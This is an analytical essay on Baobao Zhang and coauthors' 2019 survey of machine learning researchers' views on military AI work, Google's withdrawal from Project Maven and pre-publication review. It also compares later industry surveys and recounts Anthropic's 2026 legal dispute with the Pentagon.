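# Baobao Zhang's survey of machine learning researchers on military AI work and publication norms

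## How the 2019 survey came about and how it was done

In September and October 2019, the political scientist Baobao Zhang and five coauthors surveyed 524 researchers in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, reported that 58% of those who got a question on lethal autonomous weapons (systems that can target and fire on their own once a human has activated them) strongly opposed other researchers working on them. Only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. The survey also found that 59% agreed that research institutions should practise "pre-publication review", in which a paper's authors seriously discuss the ethics of publishing potentially harmful work before it comes out.

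Zhang studies what the public and elites think about AI, and is now an associate professor at Syracuse. Syracuse University's *Baobao Zhang* lists the posts she has held. In the Future of Life Institute's *Baobao Zhang*, she says she came to the subject in 2016, when she joined a team surveying machine learning researchers about the pace of progress. By the autumn of 2019 she was a postdoctoral associate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. Three of her coauthors, Markus Anderljung, Noemi Dreksler and Allan Dafoe, worked at that centre. The other two, Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz, worked at Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. Zhang designed the study with Dafoe, Anderljung and Horowitz, collected the data with Anderljung, analysed them with Dreksler, and wrote the paper with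 all five.

### Project Maven and the case for asking researchers

Zhang and her coauthors cited a 2018 employee revolt at Google over Project Maven as an example of AI workers influencing how others use their technology. Project Maven is a US Department of Defense project that uses computer vision, software that interprets images, to support military operations. Google signed an 18-month contract in September 2017 that let the department use its AI tools on drone footage, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Nolan (2026) writes in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that the footage fed into the military's targeting work. Google worked through a contractor, ECS Federal, in what The Intercept (2018) called an attempt to conceal the deal. Executives played down the contract as worth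 $9 million, but the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

The news site Gizmodo broke the story in March 2018, according to Gray (2018) in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*. More than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against the work, by the count that Zhang's team used. Gizmodo (2018) reported nearly 4,000 signatories by May, and Bloomberg reported more than 4,000 by the start of June. The signatories wanted Google to cancel the contract at once and adopt a policy against future military work. At least a dozen employees resigned, which Gizmodo described as the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Outside the company, more than 90 academics in AI, ethics and computer science signed an open letter calling on Google to end its work on Maven and support an international treaty banning autonomous weapons,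 according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*.

On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told her staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019. According to Wakabayashi and Shane's *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (2018), Google hoped to head off a rebellion. It also published a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. But when Greene made her announcement, her division was still pursuing a multibillion-dollar cloud contract with the Pentagon.

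Zhang and her coauthors chose to survey researchers because, they argued, researchers are close enough to the technology to spot new risks and develop technical remedies, and can choose to work for organisations whose values they share. It was also clear from Maven that some would refuse work they objected to. The team drew on the political science idea of an "epistemic community", a network of experts whose shared knowledge shapes policy. Such communities helped develop norms for nuclear weapons and for chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the team expected AI researchers to play a similar part.

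That last point is an expectation, and Maven supports it only in part. The people who persuaded Google were its own employees, whose departure would have hurt the company. Most of the survey's respondents worked at universities. A professor who opposes weapons research can refuse to do it and speak against it, but has no job at Google to quit. The survey is therefore better evidence of what the research community thought than of how much pressure it could put on a company.

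### The sample and the questions

The team built on a 2016 survey that had brought Zhang into the field. In that survey, Katja Grace and colleagues, including Zhang and Dafoe, had questioned people with papers accepted in 2015 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. For 2019 the team recontacted people who had taken part in 2016 and added researchers with papers at the 2018 conferences. It used only NeurIPS and ICML because they were the largest conferences, were widely cited and covered all of machine learning.

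Reusing the sampling method allowed some comparison over time. The share of respondents who wanted the field to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2019, but the comparison is loose because the team had rewritten its definition of safety research in between. The team also acknowledged that its choice of conferences leans towards theory and probably misses many industry researchers who build products and seldom publish.

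The survey ran from 16 September to 13 October 2019, about six months after Google's Maven contract was due to end and while OpenAI was still releasing its language model GPT-2 in stages for fear of misuse. The team emailed 3,030 researchers, and 524 of them (17%) completed at least part of the survey. The team offered a $250 gift card to one respondent in ten, chosen by lottery. The median respondent spent 17.4 minutes on the survey, which also covered topics outside the paper, such as forecasts of AI progress and the countries where respondents would like to work.

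Zhang and her coauthors pre-registered their analysis on the Open Science Framework, a public registry. Filing the plan in advance left them less room to search the data for the most striking comparison, though it didn't improve the quality of the sample.

To keep the survey short, the team did not ask every respondent every question. On military work, a computer randomly picked two of three applications for each respondent. Random selection keeps the groups comparable, but no question in the paper drew on all 524 people. The group sizes below come from the appendix by Zhang and colleagues. The last column, calculated from those sizes, gives the 95% margin of error when opinion splits evenly, which is when the margin is widest.

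| Question | Items shown to each person | Group size | Widest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's withdrawal from Project Maven | Single question | 453 | ±4.6 points |
| Pre-publication review | Single question | 373 | ±5.1 points |
| Work on lethal autonomous weapons | 2 of 3 applications | 306 | ±5.6 points |
| Work on surveillance tools | 2 of 3 applications | 289 | ±5.8 points |
| Work on military logistics | 2 of 3 applications | 281 | ±5.8 points |
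| Sharing one aspect of research, such as code | 3 of 7 aspects | 143 to 174 | ±7.4 to ±8.2 points |

The main figure on weapons shows how such a margin is calculated. Of the 306 people who got that question, 178 (58.2%) strongly opposed the work. The standard error of a proportion *p* in a group of *n* people is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Here it is the square root of 0.582 × 0.418 / 306, or about 2.8 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 5.5 points either way. The range is therefore about 53% to 64%, and even the low end is a narrow majority.

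The 306 people include 11 who chose "I don't know" and 3 who left the question blank. Excluding them raises the share to 61%. When calculating average scores, the team instead filled in such gaps with the overall mean. This leaves the average unchanged but makes opinion look more uniform than it is, though only slightly, because there were just 14 gaps among the 306.

### Who did not answer

A margin of error accounts only for random sampling error. It is valid only if the respondents are a random sample of machine learning researchers, which is a large assumption when 83% of those contacted did not reply.

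The team compared the careers of all the respondents with those of 446 randomly chosen non-respondents, as far as public information allowed.

| | Respondents | Non-respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Mean h-index | 14.4 | 19.7 |
| Work in academia | 80% | 68% |
| Work in industry | 35% | 36% |
| Currently PhD students | 33% | 20% |
| Men | 91% | 89% |
| Work in North America | 54% | 59% |

The h-index measures a researcher's publication and citation record; an h-index of 14 means 14 papers with at least 14 citations each. (The shares for academia and industry add up to more than 100% because some people work in both.) Respondents were more junior and more likely to work in academia than people who did not respond. The differences in gender and region are small enough to be due to chance. When the team put all the characteristics into one regression, people with a lower h-index and people with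 academic jobs were still more likely to respond, but PhD students no longer were. The team reported no evidence of "concerning levels of response bias".

That seems fair for the characteristics they could measure. The comparison rules out a sample drawn overwhelmingly from one continent or made up almost entirely of students. The surplus of academics is unlikely to have shifted the result on weapons, since the academics and industry researchers who answered gave nearly the same average score on that question. The effect of seniority is harder to judge because the paper doesn't break down the military answers by h-index.

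The imbalance between men and women among respondents mostly reflects the field, as the figure for non-respondents indicates. Men rated AI governance problems as less important than other respondents did, by about 0.28 points on a scale from 0 to 3, so a field with more women might have produced different averages.

The comparison cannot detect differences in attitude, because the views of the 2,506 non-respondents are unknown. Two postdocs with the same employer and citation record would look identical in the table, even if one worried about autonomous weapons and filled in the survey while the other had no strong view and deleted the email.

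If 58% of the 524 respondents strongly opposed weapons work, strong opponents would be a majority of all 3,030 people contacted only if at least 48% of the non-respondents felt the same. If the figure among non-respondents were 40%, the overall figure would drop to 43%. The claim that most of these researchers were *strongly* opposed is therefore fairly sensitive to non-respondents' views. The finding that weapons work was far less acceptable than logistics work is much more robust, because moderate differences between respondents and non-respondents would not close the gap between 58% and 6%.

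### Data and funding

Other researchers cannot pursue these questions in the original data, because the team did not release individual answers. It had promised respondents privacy and had told its ethics boards that it would not share individual results. People who published at the two conferences are a small population, so a country, an employer type and a citation count might be enough to identify someone. The appendix has detailed breakdowns by region, workplace and other traits, but outsiders cannot use them to reweight the sample to correct for the shortage of senior researchers.

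The survey's funders included the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR and the Minerva Research Initiative, a US Department of Defense grant programme. Defense Secretary Robert Gates launched Minerva in 2008 to fund unclassified social science at universities, according to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Minerva Research Initiative* (2020). Two of the department's offices ran it with the research offices of the Air Force and the Navy, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Awards $20.8M in Grants for Projects to Support Research*. Horowitz led a $1.04 million Minerva project on ethics and trust in autonomous systems, with collaborators at Yale and elsewhere, according to Omnia, a University of Pennsylvania publication. This may well be the grant that funded the survey, but the university's announcement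 of the award doesn't give a grant number to compare with the one Zhang and her coauthors list, FA9550-18-1-0194. Evans (2025) reports in *Save the Minerva Research Initiative — Again* that the programme has since closed.

The US military helped pay for a survey on whether researchers should work for militaries. There is little sign that this biased the results in its favour. In a 2024 call for proposals, the Department of Defense chose the research topics but expected no substantial government involvement in the funded work, and the answers to this survey were unflattering to the funder. A more plausible worry is that some of the firmest opponents of military work may have declined to answer if the invitation named the Pentagon as a sponsor, in which case the survey would understate the opposition. Zhang and her coauthors do not report what information the invitation gave about funding.

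## What researchers said in 2019 about military and surveillance work

The 2019 survey had three questions on military and intelligence work, and each respondent got two of them, in random order. All three had the same form. Respondents said whether they would "support or oppose researchers in" the country where they did their own research "working on the development of" one of these technologies:

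- lethal autonomous weapons, for that country's military
- surveillance technologies, for its intelligence agencies
- logistics algorithms to optimise storage and transport, for its military

The survey software filled in the name of the country, so a researcher in Toronto read about Canada and the Canadian military.

Each question included a one-sentence explanation. For weapons, it was the definition given earlier. For surveillance, it was that intelligence agencies could use AI to analyse more images, video, sound and text. For logistics, it was that the military could use machine learning to improve how it stores, buys and moves "weapons and food". People who supported logistics work, the mildest of the three, were therefore still accepting that colleagues might help deliver arms to troops.

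The questions were all about other researchers, so the answers measure what respondents would accept in their field, which may well be more than they would do themselves. Someone who would never take defence money may still think that colleagues are entitled to take it.

### How opinion divided

| Answer | Lethal autonomous weapons | Surveillance | Military logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly oppose | 58.2% | 20.1% | 6.0% |
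| Somewhat oppose | 15.7% | 20.8% | 8.2% |
| Neither | 14.4% | 26.0% | 36.3% |
| Somewhat support | 6.5% | 21.8% | 24.2% |
| Strongly support | 0.7% | 6.6% | 19.6% |
| Don't know | 3.6% | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| No answer | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| People asked | 306 | 289 | 281 |
| Support score (−2 to 2) | −1.30 | −0.27 | 0.46 |

The support score is the mean answer on a scale from −2 (strong opposition) to 2 (strong support). Opponents of weapons work outnumbered supporters 226 to 22, and only two people strongly supported it.

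Zhang and colleagues describe the average surveillance score of −0.27 as very weak opposition. That is fair for the average, but it obscures how divided the respondents were, with 41% opposing the work, 28% supporting it and 26% taking neither side. A company that started a surveillance project could expect serious disagreement among its researchers.

Logistics drew little opposition (14%), but it was hardly popular either. Supporters made up 44%, and the most common single answer was neutral.

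The pairing of questions may have slightly raised support for logistics. About half of the people who rated it also rated autonomous weapons, and storage software seems mild by comparison. But because the order was random, only about a quarter had already seen the weapons question. This is unlikely to explain much of a 1.76-point gap on a scale that spans four points.

### Differences between groups

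The team also broke the scores down by where respondents earned their undergraduate degrees and where they worked. The number of people behind each score is in brackets.

| Group | Lethal autonomous weapons | Surveillance | Military logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| US degree | −1.24 (65) | −0.34 (65) | 0.77 (68) |
| Chinese degree | −0.89 (41) | 0.21 (43) | 0.38 (40) |
| European degree | −1.46 (83) | −0.52 (67) | 0.22 (62) |
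| Academia | −1.31 (234) | −0.19 (216) | 0.48 (204) |
| Industry | −1.29 (82) | −0.54 (77) | 0.47 (81) |

Every group ranked the three kinds of work in the same order, and on average opposed weapons work and leaned towards accepting logistics.

The differences between groups need more caution. On surveillance, people with Chinese degrees scored 0.21 and people with European degrees −0.52, a gap of 0.73 points. The two scores have standard errors of 0.20 and 0.14, so the gap has a standard error of about 0.24 (the square root of 0.20² + 0.14²) and a 95% margin of error of about 0.48. The true gap could plausibly be anything from 0.25 to 1.21 points, so the groups very probably differ, but by an uncertain amount.

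Repeating the calculation for every pair of countries, and for academia against industry, gives twelve comparisons. Six of the gaps are larger than their margins, including those between researchers with Chinese and European degrees on weapons (0.57 points), between those with US and European degrees on logistics (0.55) and between academia and industry on surveillance (0.35). With twelve comparisons, however, some gaps could exceed their margins by chance. Under the usual strict correction, which divides the 5% error rate by the number of comparisons, only the gap between Chinese and European degrees on surveillance remains statistically significant.

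Another part of the survey supports that result. Zhang and colleagues asked people to rate, from 0 to 3, how important it was to prevent AI surveillance from violating privacy and civil liberties. People with European degrees rated it 2.81, and people with Chinese degrees rated it 2.10.

Respondents were grouped by the country of their undergraduate degree, but the questions were about the country where they did research at the time of the survey. Very few did research in China, so most of those with Chinese degrees were probably judging work for American or European agencies. Their answers therefore don't show that Chinese researchers endorsed Chinese surveillance.

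In 2019, the scores of academic and industry researchers on autonomous weapons differed by 0.02 points, with a margin of error of about 0.25. There was no sign that researchers in companies were much more relaxed about these weapons than professors and students were. Industry researchers were, if anything, more hostile to surveillance work than academics were.

### What opponents said they would do

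Respondents who somewhat or strongly opposed a kind of work got a follow-up question about which actions, if any, they would take if their own organisation decided to do it. They could choose several.

| Action | Opponents of weapons work (225) | Opponents of surveillance work (115) | Opponents of logistics work (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actively avoid the project | 75% | 74% | 73% |
| Express concern to a superior | 69% | 72% | 63% |
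| Sign a petition | 61% | 62% | 53% |
| Join a public protest | 40% | 34% | 23% |
| Speak out anonymously | 34% | 33% | 25% |
| Speak out publicly | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Resign or threaten to resign | 42% | 27% | 18% |
| Nothing | 1% | 4% | 8% |

The best-known figure from this question is that 31% of researchers would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation took up work on autonomous weapons. Zhang and colleagues repeated it in a short version of the paper in 2022. Of the 306 people who got the weapons question, 225 appear in the follow-up as opponents. The table shows that 42% of those opponents, or about 94 people, chose this option, which is 31% of all 306.

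The other 80 or so people did not see the follow-up because they had not opposed the work. The 31% is correct only if none of them would have resigned. That is a reasonable assumption, since few people quit over work they do not object to, and any error would make the figure slightly too low.

The wording of the option is a bigger problem. "Resign or threaten to resign" combines two very different acts. Resigning means losing a salary, and for some people a visa, while a threat may lead only to an awkward meeting. The answers don't show how many of the 94 people had only a threat in mind. If nine in ten did, the share who would actually leave would be about 3%. The option also fits some respondents badly. A third of them were PhD students, and it isn't obvious what a student would resign from, or whether a university department "decides" to research weapons in the way a company does.

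Google's experience also suggests that fewer researchers would resign than the survey answers imply. In the survey, opponents of weapons work chose resigning or threatening to resign about two-thirds as often as signing a petition. At Google in 2018, nearly 4,000 people signed a petition against Project Maven and about a dozen resigned. The comparison is harsh because nobody counted the threats to resign, Project Maven was not an autonomous weapon, and Google gave way before most employees had to choose. Still, the 31% is a better measure of how strongly people felt in 2019 than of how many would leave.

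Opponents' willingness to take milder actions hardly varies with the kind of work. About three-quarters would avoid the project, whether it involved weapons, surveillance or logistics. The share who would resign varies more, from 42% for weapons to 27% for surveillance and 18% for logistics (though the logistics figure represents only seven people). Part of the reason may be that opponents of weapons work felt more strongly: 79% chose "strongly oppose", against 49% of opponents of surveillance and 43% of opponents of logistics. Zhang and colleagues do not report the actions separately for strong and mild opponents, so readers cannot check whether strong opponents of surveillance were as ready to quit as strong opponents of weapons.

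Of all respondents asked about each type of project, 55% said they would avoid working on weapons, 29% on surveillance and 10% on logistics. An employer planning to staff such projects would probably care more about these figures than about resignations. The figures are minimums because people who were neutral about colleagues doing the work were not asked whether they would avoid it themselves.

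### Google's withdrawal from Project Maven

The team also asked 453 respondents about a real corporate decision, Google's choice not to renew its contract on Project Maven. Of these, 59% supported the decision (38% strongly and 21% somewhat), 23% were neutral, and 9% opposed it (6% somewhat and 3% strongly). The remaining 9% didn't know or gave no answer.

People who objected to autonomous weapons were more likely to support Google's withdrawal from Maven. When Zhang and colleagues used the weapons answers to predict the Maven answers, the coefficient was −0.47, meaning that each step towards supporting weapons work went with a drop of about half a point in support for the withdrawal. The coefficient barely changed, to −0.44, when they controlled for gender, education, location and workplace.

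The model's intercept is 0.39, so it predicts a Maven score of 0.39 for someone neutral about weapons work and 1.33 for someone strongly opposed to it. Even people who were neutral about autonomous weapons, then, tended to side slightly with Google's withdrawal. The link is moderate, with the weapons answers accounting for about 14% of the variation in the Maven answers, based on the test statistic the team reported. Many respondents evidently considered other things, such as Google's place in the world or the right of employees to be heard. The survey included a text box for people's reasons, but the team did not report the responses.

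The wording of the Maven question favoured the answer most respondents gave. Respondents read that Google had a contract on a Pentagon project that "develops and integrates computer vision algorithms to support military operations", that some employees had raised ethical concerns, and that Google had decided not to renew. They read no argument for the contract, such as protecting soldiers, reducing mistaken strikes or keeping up with rival powers. The description also left out the drone footage and its use in targeting. Mentioning these would probably have moved some people further towards supporting the withdrawal.

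An August 2018 poll of 2,000 American internet users by Brookings, a Washington think tank, gives some idea of how much a counterargument could have mattered. Asked whether AI should be developed for warfare, 30% said yes and 39% said no. When told that adversaries were already developing it, 45% said yes and 25% said no, a shift of 29 percentage points in the margin. A shift of the same size on Maven would still leave a clear lead for Google's withdrawal, cutting it from 49 points to about 20.

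An argument about keeping up with China might well have moved researchers less than it moved the public, because researchers were less worried about the race. They rated the importance of reducing risks from US-China competition over AI at a mean of 1.77 out of 3, while Americans in a 2018 survey rated it at 2.52.

Arguments for military AI do not always persuade the public either. In an experiment within the same 2018 survey, the Centre for the Governance of AI (2019) had some Americans read a national security official's case for staying ahead of China. This had little effect on their support for more investment in military AI. A warning from Elon Musk that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war lowered support. However, all the participants had already read that an arms race was beginning, so the official's case may have added little.

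The one-sided wording therefore probably inflated the 59%, but supporters would likely still have outnumbered opponents if the question had been balanced.

### Distrust of the military or dislike of the weapon

Zhang and colleagues introduced their military questions by saying that working on military AI takes a great deal of trust in how it might be used. Most respondents did not have that trust. The team asked them to suppose that various organisations could strongly shape advanced AI, and to rate how much they trusted each to do so in the public's best interests, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (a great deal). Researchers based in the US gave the US military 0.73, the US government 1.11 and Google 1.36. Of the American organisations listed, only Facebook scored lower than the military, at 0.56. Researchers outside the US gave their own country's military 0.83.

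The American public had more confidence in the US military than researchers did. In *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2020) reported that 49% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in the US military to develop AI. Only university researchers inspired as much confidence. The public gave the military a mean score of 1.56, more than twice the score from US-based researchers. The comparison is imperfect because the public was asked in June 2018 about developing AI, while researchers were asked more than a year later about shaping its development and use. Only 56 US-based researchers rated the US military, but the sampling margin on the 0.83-point gap is only about 0.21 points. The difference in wording would need to have had a very large effect to explain the rest.

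In the survey, 74% of the researchers asked about weapons work opposed it, while 14% of those asked about logistics work opposed it. Both questions concerned work for the military of the respondent's own country, and respondents were assigned to them at random, so average trust in the military should have been about the same in both groups. Distrust of the military therefore cannot by itself explain the gap. The gap has to come from what the technology does, or from distrust that matters only when the technology is dangerous.

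Comparisons between groups also suggest that trust in the US military did not drive opinions on weapons, though the samples are small. In industry, 19 researchers gave the military an average trust score of 1.00, while 39 in academia gave it 0.54, yet the two groups had almost identical weapons scores. The American public trusted the military far more than researchers did, but rated the management of autonomous weapons about as important (2.58 out of 3, against 2.47 among researchers). This second comparison is rough, because the public's version of the item was about banning the weapons and the researchers' version was about treaties to prevent their misuse.

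Zhang and colleagues did not report a direct test of whether the individual researchers who trusted the military least were also the most opposed to weapons work. Zhang and Dafoe ran a similar analysis on the public and found that people's trust in government bodies, companies or international organisations did not predict their support for developing AI. But that analysis was exploratory and concerned AI in general.

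Distrust may still have lowered support overall, and perhaps more than 44% of researchers would have backed logistics work if they had trusted the military as much as the public did. Distrust may also help explain why surveillance scored 0.73 points below logistics. Lethality can't explain that difference, since neither involves using weapons. Respondents may have objected to the spying itself or to the agencies that would do it. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, because the team changed the customer as well as the technology and never asked researchers how far they trusted intelligence agencies.

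"Lethality" only loosely describes what respondents rejected in the weapons question, because the systems described there both kill and choose their targets without a human. Some people might reject an AI system that fires by itself but accept one that helps a pilot aim, while others might reject both. The logistics answers show that most respondents did not oppose colleagues' work merely because it helped to move weapons. The survey did not include a question about weapons that a person aims and fires, so it is unknown whether respondents would have objected to them as strongly.

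## Military AI work since 2019: later surveys and what researchers did

Within two years of the 2019 survey, two American studies found that people who build AI and other software were much more open to military work. At first sight, these results contradict the survey's finding that 58% of machine learning researchers strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons.

### Two surveys of American industry

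The first of the later surveys came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, surveyed people with AI skills at US companies. Of the 140 who answered the main question, 38% felt positive about working on an AI project funded by the Department of Defense, nearly 40% felt neutral and fewer than a quarter felt negative.

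The team emailed about 4,000 people between March and May 2020 and got 160 responses, or 4%. A later CSET summary put the figures at 164 and 1.4%, but the original report explains its count in more detail. To test whether the topic put people off, the team tried an invitation that did not mention defence or national security. The response rate hardly changed, which is mildly reassuring, but the pilot rounds went to 300 people each and only 3% to 6% replied, so the test could have detected only a large effect.

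The survey also included an experiment in which each respondent read about one randomly chosen, hypothetical Pentagon contract that their employer might bid for. Of the 21 people who read about predicting extreme weather for US disaster relief, 86% were willing to work on it. Of the 19 who read about augmented reality headsets to make US soldiers more effective in battle, 42% were willing. The application clearly mattered, but the groups were so small that the 44-point gap has a margin of error of about 27 points.

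RAND, an American think tank that does much of its work for the US government, ran the second survey. Its 2022 report, *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence*, covers software engineers and other technical staff at large Silicon Valley companies and defence contractors, along with graduates of leading computer science departments. RAND collected 1,178 responses between December 2020 and April 2021, a response rate of about 1%. Two Pentagon offices, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and the Office of Net Assessment, paid for the study, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Supporting Statement*.

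RAND described a range of military uses of AI and asked how comfortable people felt with each. RAND's report, as quoted by CSET, described respondents as "overwhelmingly comfortable" with protective uses and uses away from the battlefield. These uses included managing battlefield supply chains and using force to intercept unmanned weapons. But 71% were uncomfortable with AI that used lethal force unsupervised.

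RAND also covered a case missing from the 2019 survey, in which AI recommends lethal force and a human decides. This too caused significant concern. However, iHLS's *AI for Military Uses* reports that only about a third of respondents at three Silicon Valley companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses.

### How far the results conflict

| | Conference authors, 2019 | US industry professionals, 2020 | US engineers, 2020–21 |
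|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 524 | 160 | 1,178 |
| Response rate | 17% | 4% | About 1% |
| What the answers measure | Support for colleagues doing the work | Feelings about doing the work oneself | Comfort with the military using AI |
| Weapons that fire without supervision | 74% opposed | No question | 71% uncomfortable |
| A milder use | Logistics: 14% opposed | US disaster relief: 86% willing | Supply chains: widely comfortable |

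Most of the apparent conflict arises because the surveys asked about different applications. The main CSET question mentioned only "an AI project funded by a DOD grant or contract", so respondents could imagine anything from payroll software to missile guidance. Their answers look much like the 2019 answers on military logistics, where 44% were supportive, 36% were neutral and 14% were opposed.

Differences in who was surveyed probably explain less. The CSET sample came entirely from industry and the 2019 sample mostly from universities, but academic and industry researchers in the 2019 survey gave almost the same average score on weapons. Nationality doesn't seem to explain much either, since researchers with US degrees were also firmly against weapons work.

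In the CSET survey, Aiken and colleagues also didn't ask whether respondents would work on autonomous weapons, only how familiar they were with the international debate about them. The results therefore can't show that American industry accepts such weapons. They are better evidence against a broader claim, common in the press after Project Maven, that AI experts want nothing to do with the military. The 2019 answers on logistics had already counted against that claim.

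RAND did ask about autonomous lethal force and found 71% uncomfortable with it, close to the 74% who opposed weapons work in 2019. The match is partly luck, because feeling uncomfortable about a weapon is milder than opposing work on it. But RAND's sample also included people likely to be friendlier to the armed forces. Almost 20% of the engineers at defence contractors had served in the military, against less than 2% of those in Silicon Valley, according to ExecutiveGov. RAND's figure could still be well off, because 99% of those invited did not respond. Even so, two surveys with different samples, sponsors and wording both found large majorities uneasy about weapons that fire without supervision.

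Both surveys found that very few people would resign over milder military projects. In the CSET experiment, resigning or threatening to was among the least popular responses to an employer's bid for a Pentagon contract involving headsets or weather forecasts. In 2019, just seven of the 281 people asked about logistics (about 2%) chose resignation. Of those asked about autonomous weapons that year, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, but logistics is the fairer comparison because the CSET projects were also much milder than weapons.

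### What people did about military work

The CSET survey provides some of the best evidence on behavior because Aiken and colleagues asked respondents what they had already done. Concerns about working with the Pentagon had mostly affected their choice of employer or project. Such decisions leave no petition or resignation letter, so a company that counts only protesters will miss people who chose not to apply.

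Someone who told a survey that they would actively avoid a weapons project might still contribute to one without realising it. Only 17% of respondents always knew who was funding their projects, and only 31% knew more than half the time. Just over half had worked for an organisation with Pentagon contracts, and half of those had worked directly on the funded projects.

Open protest by employees has had mixed results. Google decided in 2018 not to renew its Maven contract. That year, Microsoft employees called on their company to drop its bid for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud computing contract. Microsoft kept its bid and won the contract in October 2019, the month the machine learning survey closed. Its president, Brad Smith, had argued that the company should support the people who defend the country, and that taking part would give it a say in how the military used new technology.

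In February 2025, less than seven years after pledging not to develop AI for weapons, Google removed the pledge, and its executives argued that democracies should lead in developing AI. The 59% of respondents who supported Google's withdrawal from Project Maven were judging a decision about one contract, which does not bind a company on later contracts.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

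In 2026 the refusal came from a company, Anthropic, rather than from its employees. The Pentagon had been using Anthropic's Claude models in its operations since 2024, according to a court order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. (The Department of Defense has since taken the name Department of War.) ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) cites reports that US forces used Claude in the war with Iran through the Maven Smart System, which developed from the project that Google had left.

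Anthropic's contracts ruled out two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and the company refused on 26 February, according to the summary of a later court opinion in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

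In response, on 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the government to dangers such as spying or sabotage. They also ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the first measures, according to Huamani's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

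Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, with different results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising official policy, and had no real basis for thinking that the company would sabotage its own model. The Washington case was narrower and concerned a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. On 25 September, a panel of the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one.

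On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not yet decided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to. The exclusion still stood in late November. Both cases concern how far the government may go in punishing or excluding a supplier, so neither will settle whether Anthropic's limits were wise.

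The two uses that Anthropic refused resemble the two that researchers opposed most in 2019. The match is close for weapons but looser for surveillance, because the 2019 question did not mention mass surveillance of a country's own citizens. Researchers would probably have judged such surveillance more harshly.

### Why protests cannot be set against the 31%

On 13 March a group of staff at Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. The court docket does not give the number of signatories. The court records also do not include a count of the letters, protests and resignations at the three companies, so they are not enough to work out what share of staff took action.

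Even a complete count would be hard to compare with the 2019 figure of 31%. The researchers surveyed that year were imagining that their own organisation had decided to develop autonomous weapons. Anthropic had refused to allow that use, so its employees had no such decision to resign over. The OpenAI and Google staff who signed the brief were supporting another company in a lawsuit, which is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a job.

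The groups also differ, since most of the 2019 respondents were academics, while a company's workforce includes salespeople, lawyers and many engineers who have never published a paper. Dividing resignations by total headcount would mix these employees with researchers. The count would also miss private threats to resign, which the survey option included, because there is no resignation to record when a threat works and private threats are not counted themselves.

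A low number of departures would therefore not prove that the 2019 respondents were bluffing. A proper test would follow researchers at a company that had openly started work on autonomous weapons and record who asked for a transfer, who threatened to leave and who left.

### The arguments for refusing and for helping

Fear of doing harm is the most common objection. When Aiken and colleagues asked for the most convincing reason not to work on a Pentagon AI project, 59% of respondents mentioned it. Some worried about deaths, others about mass surveillance or officials who did not understand the technology's limits. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, has opposed military uses "very firmly", arguing that military organisations "put duty before morality".

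Bengio's argument implies that if soldiers must follow orders, developers can't count on the user's conscience to prevent misuse and must set any limits before handing over the technology. On this view, "any lawful use" offers little protection, because laws written before these systems existed may permit uses that lawmakers never considered. The 2019 respondents had good reason to find this argument persuasive, given how little they trusted the military to use AI in the public interest.

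People who favour helping the military also have a moral argument. Alexander Karp, the head of the defence software company Palantir, argues that a country that sends people into danger owes them the tools to do their job. Many engineers share the underlying aims. According to ExecutiveGov, nearly 90% of RAND's respondents thought military force was justified to defend the US and its NATO allies against aggression, and more than three-quarters saw China and Russia as serious threats. If capable researchers stay away, soldiers may get worse systems, and less careful people may build them.

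AFPI, a Trump-aligned think tank that filed a brief for the government, accepts that a company may criticise officials and turn down their business, but objects to a supplier becoming essential to military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, so this is a serious argument against letting companies set military policy. It is a less convincing defence of the government's actions, because the Pentagon could have declined Anthropic's terms and bought from another supplier without barring contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic.

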